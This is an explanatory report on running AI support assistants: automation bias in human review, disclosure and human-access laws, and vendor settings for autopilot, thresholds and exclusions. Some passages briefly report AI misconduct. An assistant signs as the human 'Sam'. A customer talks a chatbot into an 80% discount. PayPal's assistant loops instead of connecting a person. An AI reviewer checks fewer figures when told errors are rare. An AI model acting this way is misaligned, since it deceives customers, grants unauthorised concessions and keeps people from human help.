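Biro and colleagues published the closest test in 2025. They gave 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written draft reply to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelt a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug.

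In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI-generated drafts, four of which contained errors. Each error was missed by at least 13 doctors. On average, a doctor missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts, and 75% thought they were safe to use.

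Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited each faulty draft without correcting the error. An edit is therefore poor evidence that someone checked the facts. People fix the greeting and tone because they can see what's wrong with them, but they leave an error in the vaccination schedule because they'd have to look it up to notice.

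The study is only a partial guide to customer support. It was small, and no patients were waiting for the replies, so the doctors may have taken less care than usual. It also had no comparison group of doctors answering the same messages from scratch, who might have missed the blood clot too. Support questions are mostly simpler, and a returns period is easier to look up than a diagnosis. But doctors have far more training than most support staff, and stronger reasons to be careful. Errors were also common in the experiment, at four drafts in 18. Biro and colleagues suspect that the doctors' attention slipped because most of the drafts were fine. If so, reviewers should be even less attentive when an assistant is wrong only once in 50 drafts. A support team's figure could differ from the study's two-thirds, but the study shows that a company can't assume its own figure is low.

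Larger experiments help to explain the misses. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to each check ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Those who had to correct any wrong figure they found accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag them. People sceptical about AI caught errors more reliably than enthusiasts did, and bonus pay for accuracy made no consistent difference.

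In most support software, a reviewer can approve a draft with one click, but correcting it means finding the policy and rewriting the paragraph.

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, observed that kind of choice at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. In a four-week experiment in early 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned about half of 5,940 newer support agents to get an assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. On an average day, an agent with the assistant sent a suggestion unedited in 21.9% of chats and an edited one in 7.0%. Only the unedited share rose steadily over the four weeks.

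Sending a good suggestion unedited is right, so these figures alone don't show carelessness. With the assistant, agents identified the customer's issue 8.2% faster and got slightly better ratings, but just as many customers came back with the same issue within three days. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and more customers came back. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how these agents juggled several chats at once, which would be a drawback of draft mode unrelated to rubber-stamping. They don't blame over-reliance, because the best agents used the suggestions least.

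Some evidence suggests that experts are less likely to accept an AI's mistakes. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Several of the nine used paid online participants on tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that didn't find the bias used experts on tasks from their own field. Support agents are closer to these experts, but Biro's doctors were too, and they still missed most of the errors.

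Replacing the human reviewer with an AI reviewer doesn't remove the problem. In Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer checked nine figures in each of several short briefs. When he told it that the drafting model made errors ten times less often than it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. When he gave it the true error rate, it let none through.

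Poor review also distorts the error data that review is supposed to produce. If 5% of drafts are wrong and reviewers catch a third of them, the company will record an error rate under 2%. At that catch rate, the 352 drafts marked correct in Lijo's calculation would be compatible with a true error rate of about 2.5%, three times the limit the company thought it had established, and the company would switch on autopilot with too much confidence.

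Even so, catching a third of the errors is better than catching none, unless reviewers add too many of their own, which can happen. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of more than 100 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the AI alone or the best people alone. The value of human sending as a default therefore depends on the quality of the review. A company that gives its staff ten seconds per draft still has the delay and much of the cost, but gets little protection from errors.

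### Human error and human signatures

Human review may seem hard to justify if people make as many mistakes as the assistant. At Alibaba, 38% of customers came back within three days with the same issue. At the software company Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, agents failed to resolve 18% of chats before the assistant was introduced. Both results are far from perfect, but neither figure is an error rate, since a customer who gets a correct answer about a slow refund may still come back. In medicine, one study in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* compared ten replies by GPT-3.5 with ten by doctors and found no significant difference in accuracy.

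This objection would be decisive against a ban, because a ban would keep people in charge even where the software had proved more accurate. It is weaker against a default, because a shop can't know whether the assistant is more accurate than its staff until it has compared the two on its own emails. Human review is also useful even if the employee is no more accurate than the assistant, as long as the two tend to make different mistakes. An employee who sometimes forgets the clearance rule will still catch some of the drafts that break it.

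A signature can also mislead the customer. If a reply ends "Best wishes, Priya", the customer will think Priya wrote it, and can't easily tell if an AI did. In the GPT-3.5 study, readers recognised 73% of the AI replies as AI but only 50% of the doctors' replies as human. If Priya only skimmed the draft for eight seconds, her name gives the customer false assurance and lets the company blame her for an arrangement she didn't choose.

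Automatic replies can also carry a human-sounding name, as Cursor's "Sam" did, so autopilot doesn't solve this problem. A better solution is to tell the customer that an AI assistant drafted the reply and Priya checked it, which is honest only if she did.

### Klarna's change of course

Klarna, a buy-now-pay-later company, is the case people cite most often against automatic support. *Klarna Grapples with AI-Led Customer Service* (Fisher, 2025) recounts that the company launched an AI assistant it claimed could do the work of 700 full-time agents. According to the summary in Sequoia Capital's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, the assistant got better results than the company's earlier, human-only system.

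In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given cost too much weight in organising its support, which resulted in "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). He said customers should always be able to reach a human, and Klarna began testing a scheme in which people log in and answer customers remotely. He hoped the scheme would eventually replace Klarna's few thousand outsourced agents, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*.

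Klarna's reversal was smaller than many headlines suggested. heise online's *After AI offensive* points out that those few thousand agents had been there all along, so customers never had to rely on AI alone. A spokesperson told Fortune that Klarna was "very much still AI-first". Siemiatkowski clarified his remarks later that month, and March (2025), in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, took him to mean that the company was keeping its AI support.

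Klarna's experience suggests that a company which judges automation mainly by cost can miss a fall in quality until it is large. It is little evidence for or against draft mode. Siemiatkowski's remarks don't distinguish wrong answers from poor tone or trouble reaching a person. His remedy was to make people easier to reach, and he didn't propose that they review the assistant's replies before customers saw them.

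### What vendors gain from autopilot

A vendor that advises a business on whether to switch on autopilot may have a financial interest in the decision. Help Scout charges $0.75 each time its automatic assistant resolves a conversation, on top of a fee for each staff account, while its paid plans include drafts for human review at no extra charge. A customer that moves 1,000 conversations a month from drafts to automatic replies pays about $750 more. These prices come from Indriawan, who has an interest in making the fees look large because he writes for eesel, a competitor that charges a fixed monthly price.

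A buyer who pays per resolution doesn't pay when the assistant fails, but this depends on how a resolution is defined. If a vendor counts every conversation in which the customer stops writing, it also gets paid when customers give up or believe a wrong answer.

Vendors also have incentives to keep people involved. Those that charge per staff account earn more when a business keeps more people in its inbox, and any vendor will lose customers if its assistant embarrasses them. A vendor paid per resolution that still ships its product with automatic sending off is giving up revenue, at least for a while, which is some reason to believe its caution is sincere. Indriawan also recommends starting with drafts only. A business should still calculate its error rate from its own checked drafts, not the vendor's sales figures.

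### What real review takes

Reviewers need enough time. Lijo's model gives a rough idea of how much. If a draft contains an error that takes κ minutes to find on average, a reviewer who spends *V* minutes on the draft finds it with probability

$$s(V) = 1 - e^{-V/\kappa}.$$

Suppose κ is one minute, the shop gets 5,000 drafts a week, and 5% of them (250) contain an error. The time in the table covers reading and checking but not rewriting.

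| Time per draft | Errors found | Staff hours per week | Wrong replies still sent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 seconds | 28% | 28 | 179 |
| 1 minute | 63% | 83 | 92 |
| 2 minutes | 86% | 167 | 34 |
| 3 minutes | 95% | 250 | 12 |

The formula comes from the theory of searching for hidden objects, and nobody has fitted it to data on support staff, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern. Reviewers who spend 20 seconds on a draft catch few errors. With longer reviews, they catch far fewer errors in the third minute than in the second.

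Making errors easier to find helps as much as extra time. If the reviewer can see the returns policy and the customer's order beside the draft, κ might fall to 30 seconds, and she would then catch as many errors in one minute as she did before in two. She should see the policy itself, because an explanation that the assistant writes for its own answer can make people trust the answer more whether or not it's right. According to the research that *Trusting the Tool* summarises, explanations reduce over-reliance when they make the answer easy to verify.

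People also rely less on a machine's answer when they have to decide for themselves before seeing it. Elastic's engineers do roughly this. They consult the company's documentation and past cases before they consider the assistant's suggestions, and reproduce the customer's problem where they can. This suits complex technical faults, but for a question about a lamp it would take nearly as long as writing the reply. A shop might therefore use it only for a small sample of drafts and for those where a mistake would cost the most.

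Targets can undo all of this. The agents whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied typically earned bonuses for meeting targets, usually for chats per hour and the share of chats resolved. Managers said these bonuses made up 20 to 40 percent of take-home pay. An agent paid this way who stops to check a draft loses money if the draft is fine, as it usually is. A company that wants real review should not reward drafts approved per hour. It should not expect an accuracy bonus to fix the problem either, since Beck and colleagues found no consistent effect from one. Making corrections quicker looks more promising. A reviewer could mark a sentence as wrong with one click and let the assistant redraft it, or pass the message to a colleague without losing credit for it.

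The only way to know whether reviewers catch errors is to test them, as Biro and colleagues did. A shop can slip drafts with known errors into the queue and count how many its staff stop. The software must block any of these drafts that a reviewer approves, and staff should know that the tests happen, but not when. The planted errors should resemble the assistant's real ones, such as a fluent reply that applies the ordinary returns period to a clearance item, because a spelling mistake tests very little. Some of the drafts should be correct replies to the wrong question, such as the explanation of bank transfers sent to a customer who has reported fraud.

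It makes sense to start these tests in a reviewer's first week because, according to research summarised in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, early experience with a system strongly shapes how people use it later. Small tests give rough estimates; if staff catch 30 of 40 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be between 60% and 86%. That is still precise enough to tell a working review from one like the doctors', and the shop can use the estimate to correct its error records. If reviewers catch 75% of errors and find 30 in a thousand drafts, the drafts contained about 40 errors, and about ten reached customers.

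## Legal duties when software answers customers

A company can be liable for a support reply that misleads a customer, as Air Canada was, whether an employee or an assistant sends it. The company also has to act on a customer's request to cancel a subscription or see her personal data, no matter which of them reads her email. In some places, a company that sends replies automatically may also have to tell customers that they are dealing with software and give them a way to reach a person.

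Neither the EU's AI Act nor the recent measures in California and New York City require a person to approve every support reply. A company shouldn't assume that a rule imposes this duty unless the duty is in its text.

### Telling customers that software is answering

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied to AI systems that interact directly with people. Providers must design these systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI by the start of the first interaction, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but didn't change the date for this duty.

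The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. For a support assistant, that is usually the vendor. A shop that buys the assistant should leave the vendor's disclosure line on, and a company that builds its own has to write a disclosure line. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower).

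An assistant on autopilot clearly interacts with customers directly. In draft mode, the duty probably doesn't apply, because the customer is corresponding with an employee who used software to write. That distinction is harder to defend if the employee approves each draft after eight seconds.

California's AB 1609 covers only businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally, and only their dealings with customers whose account address is in California. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), a covered business may not represent a customer service chatbot as human. It must also disclose, in the medium the chatbot uses, that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would be likely to think otherwise. The definition of a chatbot doesn't mention chat windows,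 so an assistant that answers by email probably counts. A business would find it hard to defend an assistant that signs itself "Sam" without disclosing that it is artificial.

Smaller companies still have to follow an older California law against making people think a bot is human in order to sell them something. The law firm O'Melveny explains that the state's companion chatbot law excludes chatbots used only for customer service, so it usually doesn't apply to these companies.

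Fox Rothschild's *California AB 1609 Requires Large Businesses To Disclose AI Customer Service Bots* (2026) notes that Maine and Utah also have bot disclosure laws. Maine's law, like California's, depends on whether a reasonable consumer could mistake the bot for a person. Utah's generally requires disclosure when the customer clearly asks whether they are talking to a bot.

### Reaching a person

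AB 1609's 15-minute limit for connecting customers to a person is flexible. A covered business must give customers a simple way to ask for a person on every platform where it provides customer service, at least during its regular business hours. It must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or give her a specific appointment within one business day, so a customer who asks on Friday afternoon can get an appointment on Monday. The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail.

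Once the customer has reached an agent, the business must make a good-faith effort to keep any further wait under 15 minutes and all waits combined under an hour. Commercially reasonable measures designed to achieve compliance meet this standard, so one missed deadline isn't automatically a violation. The law excuses delays caused by emergencies and outages, and it exempts credit reporting agencies, many hospital communications and some regulated phone and water services.

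Only public prosecutors can enforce AB 1609 directly. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Customers might still be able to sue over a violation under the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to National Law Review's *California’s New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access*. In October 2025, Newsom also signed a narrower law for food delivery platforms. If automation can't solve a customer's problem, the platform must let them reach a person promptly, Customer Experience Dive reports.

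The lamp shop is far too small for California's AB 1609 to apply, but New York City's proposed rules might. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection published them on 20 October 2026. They would cover phone menus and rule-based chatbots as well as AI, and might reach businesses outside the city that communicate with its residents, according to National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems*. They appear to have no revenue threshold like AB 1609's. Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026) says airlines and national banks would fall outside the rules because they are under federal jurisdiction, but National Law Review treats the position of banks as an open question.

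Businesses would have to tell customers at the start that the system is automated and offer a one-step way to reach a person, such as a button or "Press 0". If nobody is free or the queue is unreasonably long, a business could offer an alternative. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) lists several, including staffed hours, an email address, and a callback request with a stated time for the answer. If a business offered no route to a person, the city would presume that it was breaking the rule unless it proved otherwise. A company could still run its chat without staff at night, provided it told customers how and when to reach someone.

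The proposal would also ban companies from advertising customer service while "repeatedly and unreasonably" sending people to unhelpful menus, or giving them "unresponsive, irrelevant, or erroneous information", according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). It isn't clear whether "repeatedly and unreasonably" also applies to the wrong answers. If it doesn't, a single wrong reply might be a violation, and a company that sends 5,000 automatic replies a week at 99% accuracy would risk 50 violations a week. Steven Fulop, head of the business group Partnership for New York City, similarly asked how anyone would decide whether a chatbot had really solved a customer's problem. The fines would be $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for later ones, according to Infobae.

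These rules were still a proposal on 26 November 2026, when WilmerHale published *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), and the draft gives no effective date. National Law Review lists both the public hearing and the comment deadline as 19 November, but Legal 500 lists both as 18 December.

Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown, doubts that access to a person will help much if that person has to follow a script or lacks the authority to fix the problem. Customers may also have trouble reaching a person at all. *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (Elliott, 2026) describes what happened to Amy Pollick after hackers emptied her PayPal account. PayPal's assistant offered to connect her to a person, but when she typed "Yes", it repeated the offer word for word. She went through this loop four times.

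### Laws that require human review

Some laws require human involvement in certain decisions about people, but they don't cover ordinary support replies. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing a loan would normally meet that threshold, unlike refusing to take back a lamp. Where the article allows such decisions, it usually gives the person a right to human intervention.

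From 1 January 2027, Colorado's SB 26-189 will let consumers ask for an algorithm's adverse decision about something like credit or housing to be reviewed by a trained person who can overturn it. The state was still working on the detailed rules on 26 October. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that participants at a hearing that day disagreed about what makes a review meaningful. The review comes after the decision, so the law doesn't stop software from sending the first answer.

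Georgia has gone further for health insurance. Elliott reports that the state's law, which takes effect in 2027, lets insurers use AI to speed up prior authorisation, the approval some treatments need in advance, but requires a person to review and approve every refusal before it goes out. An insurer there therefore can't use autopilot for those refusals, however accurate its assistant is.

### Messages that start a legal process

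A customer can start a legal process without using any legal language. Someone who emails an online shop in the EU to ask "What do you have on me?" has probably made a formal request for their personal data. The duties in the table apply whether a person or an AI assistant sends the reply.

| Customer's message | Rule | What the company must do | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
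| "This charge on my credit card is wrong" | US Fair Credit Billing Act | Acknowledge a valid written notice within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most | In force |
| "Cancel my subscription" | New York City's Click-to-Cancel rule | Let the customer cancel through the medium she used to sign up, without obstruction or unreasonable delay | In force since 1 October 2026 |
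| "I don't owe this debt" | New York City's SHIELD rule on debt collection | Accept the dispute at any stage, through any channel the collector has used | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| "What do you have on me?" | GDPR | Answer within one month, or up to three for complex requests | In force since 2018 |
| "Delete my data" | California Consumer Privacy Act | Confirm receipt within 10 business days and answer within 45 days, with one extension possible | In force, with a recent amendment that widens the right |
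| "Stop texting me" | Federal Communications Commission rules | Stop within 10 business days | In force, with a shorter deadline under consideration |

Suppose a customer emails her credit card company that a hotel charged her twice. The assistant replies, accurately, that a duplicate charge is often a temporary hold that disappears within a week. But if her email was a valid notice of a billing error, the company must acknowledge it, investigate, and stop trying to collect the disputed amount in the meantime. If nobody opens a case, the company will miss its deadlines. Her email is a valid notice only if it reached an address the company has named for billing errors, so the company needs to know whether its support inbox is one.

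Cancellations raise a similar problem. A subscriber in Brooklyn asks a meal-kit company to stop her boxes, and the assistant correctly tells her that she can cancel from her account page. If she signed up on the website, that may be all New York City's rule requires. If she signed up in the chat, she must be able to cancel there too. A company that breaks the rule may have to refund everything it charged after her first attempt to cancel, according to National Law Review's *New York City Adopts Click-to-Cancel Subscription Rule*. If her requests went unread for six weeks at $60 a week, that refund would be $360. The assistant also risks breaking the rule if it offers her a discount to stay, because companies may not make such offers while obstructing or delaying a cancellation, as National Law Review's *NYC Finalizes Click-to-Cancel and Hotel Junk Fees Rules* (2026) explains.

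Sometimes an automatic reply is enough. Under California's privacy regulations, a business that receives a deletion request through the wrong channel may tell the customer how to submit it properly, which an assistant can do well. But an email address may itself be an official channel, and instructions for submitting a request don't answer one the customer has already sent there. National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* reports that a newly signed amendment requires some online-only businesses to offer a web form or portal in addition to an email address.

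New York City's SHIELD rule makes it harder to identify disputed debts by channel or date. Federal rules generally give stronger protections only to written disputes that arrive within a 30-day period. Under SHIELD, a customer can dispute a debt by text message months later if the collector has texted her before. National Law Review's *NYC’s SHIELD Debt Collection Rule* notes that the rule can also apply to the original lender once it begins defined debt collection procedures. The rule limits collectors to three contacts per account in seven days across all channels, so an assistant's follow-ups need to be counted together with calls made by staff.

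The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2023 chatbot report described risks, including missed disputes, but created no legal duties. In August 2024 the White House promised that the Bureau would begin writing a rule to let customers reach a person by pressing a single button, but Elliott reports that the Bureau never proposed one. In May 2025, under new leadership, the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, mostly interpretive rules, policy statements and similar formal guidance. The chatbot report never had that status. It is now useful mainly as history. A bank that misses a billing dispute can still violate the Fair Credit Billing Act, which doesn't depend on the report.

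### What the duties mean for the settings

A company that serves customers in several places can use one disclosure line for all of them. The line should go at the top of the first automatic message, because customers may not read as far as a note below the signature. It can also give customers a way to reach a person, as in "This reply comes from our AI assistant. Reply PERSON to reach our staff." The assistant should recognise other ways of asking for a person, since few customers will use the exact word.

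The company should test that route by sending requests from an ordinary customer account, in chat and by email, and checking that someone with authority to help answers. This could have exposed the loop at PayPal. The company should also send a request at 2 a.m. to check that the assistant gives the right staffed hours. Vendors have started to adapt. Zendesk, which sells support software, no longer charges for conversations that a person finishes, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). That removes one incentive for a vendor to keep customers away from staff.

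New York City's proposal would require businesses to keep machine-readable records of these interactions for at least three years, along with documents about the system. Even without such a rule, a company needs records to show that it tried to meet California's time limits or answered a data request within a month. For each message, it should store what the customer wrote, the reply, when the reply was sent, and whether a person approved it. If the customer asked for a person, the record should show when she asked and when someone responded. These records contain personal data, so the company must also be able to find them when a customer asks for her data or wants it deleted.

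Billing disputes, cancellations, debt disputes, data requests and opt-outs should be on the exclusion list unless the company has built and tested a process that completes them automatically. The filter has to check the customer's message, because a reply can get a high confidence score even when the company hasn't met its duty. Draft mode needs the same filter, since reviewers can miss these requests too, and the legal deadline may already be running while a draft waits in an ordinary queue.

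## Choosing which replies may be sent automatically

After a company puts legally sensitive messages on its exclusion list, it has to decide how the assistant should handle each remaining kind of message. The assistant could send a reply, draft one for staff or stay out of the conversation. The choice depends partly on the software, because some products have one setting for the whole assistant and others have a separate setting for each topic.

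### Who switches autopilot on

Fin's email replies are off by default, according to Sher, and whoever switches them on needs billing permissions if the business hasn't yet accepted the terms and conditions. If a trial ends and the business later returns on a paid plan, Fin stays off for email until someone switches it on again. Salesforce completed its purchase of Fin, the company formerly called Intercom, on 10 September 2026 (Salesforce, 2026), so these are now the defaults of a Salesforce product.

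Microsoft requires extra steps before its Case Management Agent, part of Dynamics 365 Customer Service, can send emails by itself. An administrator has to create a user account for the agent, connect a shared mailbox to it and select full automation. Drafts for staff to review need neither the account nor the mailbox, so a company is unlikely to switch from drafts to automatic sending by accident.

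Modes are easier to change in the chatbot that HighLevel's *Conversations AI* describes. A user can switch it between off, suggestive (draft mode) and auto-pilot on a settings page, through a programming interface or by typing a request to a built-in AI helper. If the software detects no "mode signal" during setup, it defaults to suggestive. This implies that the software can choose another mode based on something the user tells it, so the business should check the mode after setup.

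The head of support should decide which topics the assistant may answer without review, using the error rate in checked drafts, and write those topics down. An administrator can then change the setting. Having a billing permission or an administrator's account doesn't mean that someone knows how often the assistant is wrong.

### One setting or many

The simplest products have one mode for the whole assistant. At Trengo, which sells AI agents for customer conversations, the business picks a mode for each agent. In Supervised Mode, a person approves every reply and every action, such as closing a conversation. After 30 days the agent stops drafting, and the business has to switch on Autopilot or ask for more time. Trengo doesn't charge the business or move it to Autopilot automatically.

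Thirty days is enough to test common questions but not rare ones. If 50 customers a week ask about returning clearance goods, the shop sees about 214 drafts in 30 days. Even if all of them are correct, the true error rate could be as high as 1.4%, above the 0.85% limit in Lijo's example. The shop would then have to use the same mode for well-tested and barely tested topics, unless separate agents handled them.

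Some products have a separate setting for each channel. To connect an advanced Zendesk AI agent to email, an administrator creates a trigger that starts the agent. The trigger's default conditions include a public comment and the email channel, neither of which restricts the topic. Zendesk's *Default ticket trigger and automations created for AI agents* describes an older version, in which the software created the trigger automatically when someone published the agent to email.

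A channel setting is too broad for a company whose emails range from trivial to binding. In *Create guardrails for Customer Agent on email channels*, martechaa says one business couldn't use the assistant from HubSpot, another support-software company, for email because it could answer every email that met its confidence threshold. The user wanted topic rules, an approval queue and a stricter threshold for email than for chat. This is one customer's account, and HubSpot may have changed the product since.

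Microsoft sets the level of automation for each line of business. The levels are full automation, drafts that a representative must review and send, shadow mode, and disabled. In shadow mode, the agent writes replies to live cases but doesn't send them. Microsoft's setup instructions don't name a starting level, so an administrator should check it for each line of business.

Microsoft's *Resolve customer emails autonomously with AI* (2026) announced a related feature for release on 30 September. By default, it answers emails without opening a case, and creates one if the customer isn't satisfied or the problem remains. An administrator has to enable it and choose the level for each line of business. If a customer believes a wrong answer, the feature may never open a case, so staff need to sample the sent emails as well as review cases to find such mistakes.

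A line of business can still include very different messages. "Returns" might cover both a question about the deadline and a demand for £450. Relay's *Resolve Tickets Before an Agent Ever Opens Them*, a sales page for Switch Labs' support software, describes a finer division, in which the business switches on one category of reply at a time. The software sends a reply only if it reaches a minimum score, which ranges from 90% to 98% depending on the type of reply. Categories that involve judgement stay locked until past results provide what Switch Labs calls "statistical proof".

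Finer categories take longer to test. If each category needs 352 correct drafts, 20 categories need 7,040. A category with ten messages a week would take about 35 weeks. A shop can begin with the few categories that account for most of its email and leave the rest in draft mode.

The smallest unit for which the mode can be set is a single conversation. OpenCX, which makes an AI support assistant, approved the design in *“Set Conversation Mode” workflow action* (2026) in June. Under the existing system, the channel's setting and any topic rules determined a conversation's mode when it began, and no later step could change it. The new action would move a conversation to autopilot if the request looked low-risk, or to draft mode if the customer mentioned a refund of more than $500.

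### Rules that override the score

Suppose the shop requires a manager to approve any refund above £200. A customer asks for £450 back, and the assistant drafts a reply granting it, with a confidence score of 0.97. If the score is well calibrated, about 97 in 100 such replies are correct. A hundred such refunds would commit the shop to £45,000, including about £1,350 in error.

The other £43,650 is also a problem because no manager approved it. Managers also spot fraud and decide when to make an exception, and a score for whether the reply matches the returns policy doesn't measure either. Customers might learn that the assistant grants large refunds without a check and start making false claims, which would make the accuracy of past replies a poor guide to future ones.

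The rule therefore has to work separately from the score. Let *m* be the topic of the customer's message and *E* the set of excluded topics. Let *a* be the action or promise in the reply and *A* the set of actions that need a person. With score *s* and threshold τ, the software sends the reply only if

$$m \notin E \quad\text{and}\quad a \notin A \quad\text{and}\quad s \ge \tau.$$

A high score can't make up for failing either of the other conditions, but it could if the software mixed risk into the score. For example, if the software subtracted 0.10 from the score of any reply about money, the refund reply's score would drop from 0.97 to 0.87 and still pass a threshold of 0.85. The design in Nylas' *Build an email support agent* avoids this by keeping the confidence threshold and the risk tier as separate gates.

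Most exclusion lists are based on topics. Freshdesk, which makes help-desk software, lets a business enter topics or keywords, and messages that match them always go to a person, even when the assistant has a relevant answer. Freshdesk suggests including safety incidents, large refund requests and media inquiries, but the business has to switch the list on and fill it in. Relay's list is fixed and covers chargebacks, legal threats, injuries, press inquiries and negotiations. Exclusions can also depend on language. Microsoft's agent hands a case over without drafting a reply if it can't find a supported language for the customer.

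Excluding specific actions instead of whole topics lets the assistant answer more messages. If the shop excludes the topic of refunds, staff have to answer everyone who asks how long a refund takes. If it only bars the assistant from granting refunds above £200, the assistant can answer those questions. But the shop then needs software that can tell an explanation from a promise, and the software may miss a promise that the assistant words in an unexpected way.

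Fin can pause for human approval of a single action. Perrott, in *Human in the Loop approvals for Fin Procedures*, describes a step that pauses a scripted task, such as a refund, and asks a member of staff to decide. The staff member sees the customer's details and answers, and then Fin continues. Whoever builds the task has to add another step that reads the answer. Without that step, Fin can't use the answer, so a refund could go ahead even after a manager refused it.

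A check on the finished reply can catch promises that the filter on incoming messages would miss. The British customer who talked a chatbot into 80% off began with arithmetic, so a topic filter would not have stopped the first messages. Microsoft introduced rules for outgoing emails in June 2026. A business can set how strictly they apply to each type of policy, and the default is medium, according to Microsoft's *Policy strictness control for governance rules* (2026).

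Microsoft gives an example in which its agent makes a commitment without human involvement. A customer reports a defective product, and the agent checks the warranty and emails a confirmation that a replacement is on the way. The shop might accept this for a £15 lamp, but it should require human approval for a £450 chandelier, even if the warranty check is equally reliable for both.

### Send, draft or escalate

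Freshdesk's assistant either replies or passes the ticket to a person. Weav's *Email settings* describes a product with two cut-offs, like SwiftCase's. Between them, the assistant drafts a reply for a person to review. Below the lower cut-off, a "safety floor", the conversation goes to a person, who doesn't use the assistant's reply.

The middle outcome saves staff time. In the example of 100 drafts, 40 score below 0.85. With two outcomes, staff write all 40 replies themselves, which takes five hours at seven and a half minutes each. With a floor at 0.70, 20 of those drafts fall between the two cut-offs, and 16 of the 20 are correct. If staff spend two minutes reviewing each one, and spot and rewrite the four incorrect drafts, these 20 replies take 70 minutes instead of 150.

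Showing staff the lowest 20 drafts too would save another 65 minutes by the same estimate. But six are wrong, and reviewers who catch three quarters of errors would send one or two of those six. That risk is a good reason to escalate a legal threat without a draft.

In *Fin AI* (2026), an April 2026 request on Intercom's forum, a marketplace business complained that it had to either let Fin answer emails or write replies from scratch, with no option for Fin to draft them for staff. Sher's guide now mentions an option for staff to check Fin's email replies before they are sent.

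Zendesk's auto assist has a confidence mode that suggests a reply only when the software is confident that the reply is correct, but a member of staff still has to approve or edit it. The mode is still in early access, and an administrator has to turn it on. It learns from how staff respond to suggestions, so careless approval could train it to suggest wrong answers. Zendesk also reports the share of suggestions that staff approve, which may differ from the share that are correct.

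### Delays before sending

A company could also hold each automatic reply for ten minutes so that staff can stop it. This suits email but not chat. If nobody reads the reply in that time, it goes to the customer, whereas in draft mode it would stay in the queue.

If the shop sends 3,000 automatic replies in a 37.5-hour week, 80 pass through the delay each hour. A reviewer paid to watch them full-time would have 45 seconds for each. If errors take a minute to find on average, the reviewer would catch about half of them, according to the formula for review time.

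A delay is more useful against an error that affects many replies. If someone discovers at 10:05 that the assistant is giving the wrong returns period, they can stop the 13 or so replies still waiting. The delay also gives the customer time to write again with a correction, and neither benefit requires anyone to read every reply.

Perrott's approval step has a safer timeout. If nobody responds in time, Fin tells the customer it is passing the conversation to the team, then does so. The business can also pause the timer outside office hours. A company that builds its own send delay should do the same, because a ten-minute window to stop a reply doesn't help when nobody is working.

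### What happens at night

Relay's sales page lists after-hours and weekend cover first among the uses of its autopilot. A company using it should keep the same threshold and exclusions at those times as during working hours, unless it has worked out how much harm both longer waits and wrong replies would do. Customers wait longest for staff after hours, which may tempt the company to lower the threshold, but the assistant is no more accurate then, and a wrong reply is likely to go uncorrected for longer.

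Outside business hours, messages that the assistant can't answer need a different route. Freshdesk lets a business send tickets from those hours to a separate group, such as an on-call team, and tell customers when to expect an answer. Refund requests can wait until morning, but the on-call group must include a person who will see a message that can't wait, such as one from someone who may harm himself.

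A company might use Freshdesk's daily limit on conversations to run a small trial, but the count restarts at midnight, so the trial could consist almost entirely of replies sent while no staff are watching. For example, a shop that gets 5,000 emails a week, spread evenly around the clock, would use up a limit of 25 before 1 a.m.

### How the products compare

This table shows what each product does before a business changes the settings, and how it divides control.

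| Product | Default | Unit of control | Form of threshold | Exclusions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fin on email | No replies until someone sets it live | Audience, address or topic | No score to set in the email setup | Topics and conditions the business defines; direct requests for a person |
| Freshdesk | No starting level named; High recommended | Whole agent | High or Medium caution | Topics and keywords the business enters |
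| Microsoft | Needs an administrator to enable it; no starting level named | Line of business | Four levels of automation, no score to set | Cases without a supported language |
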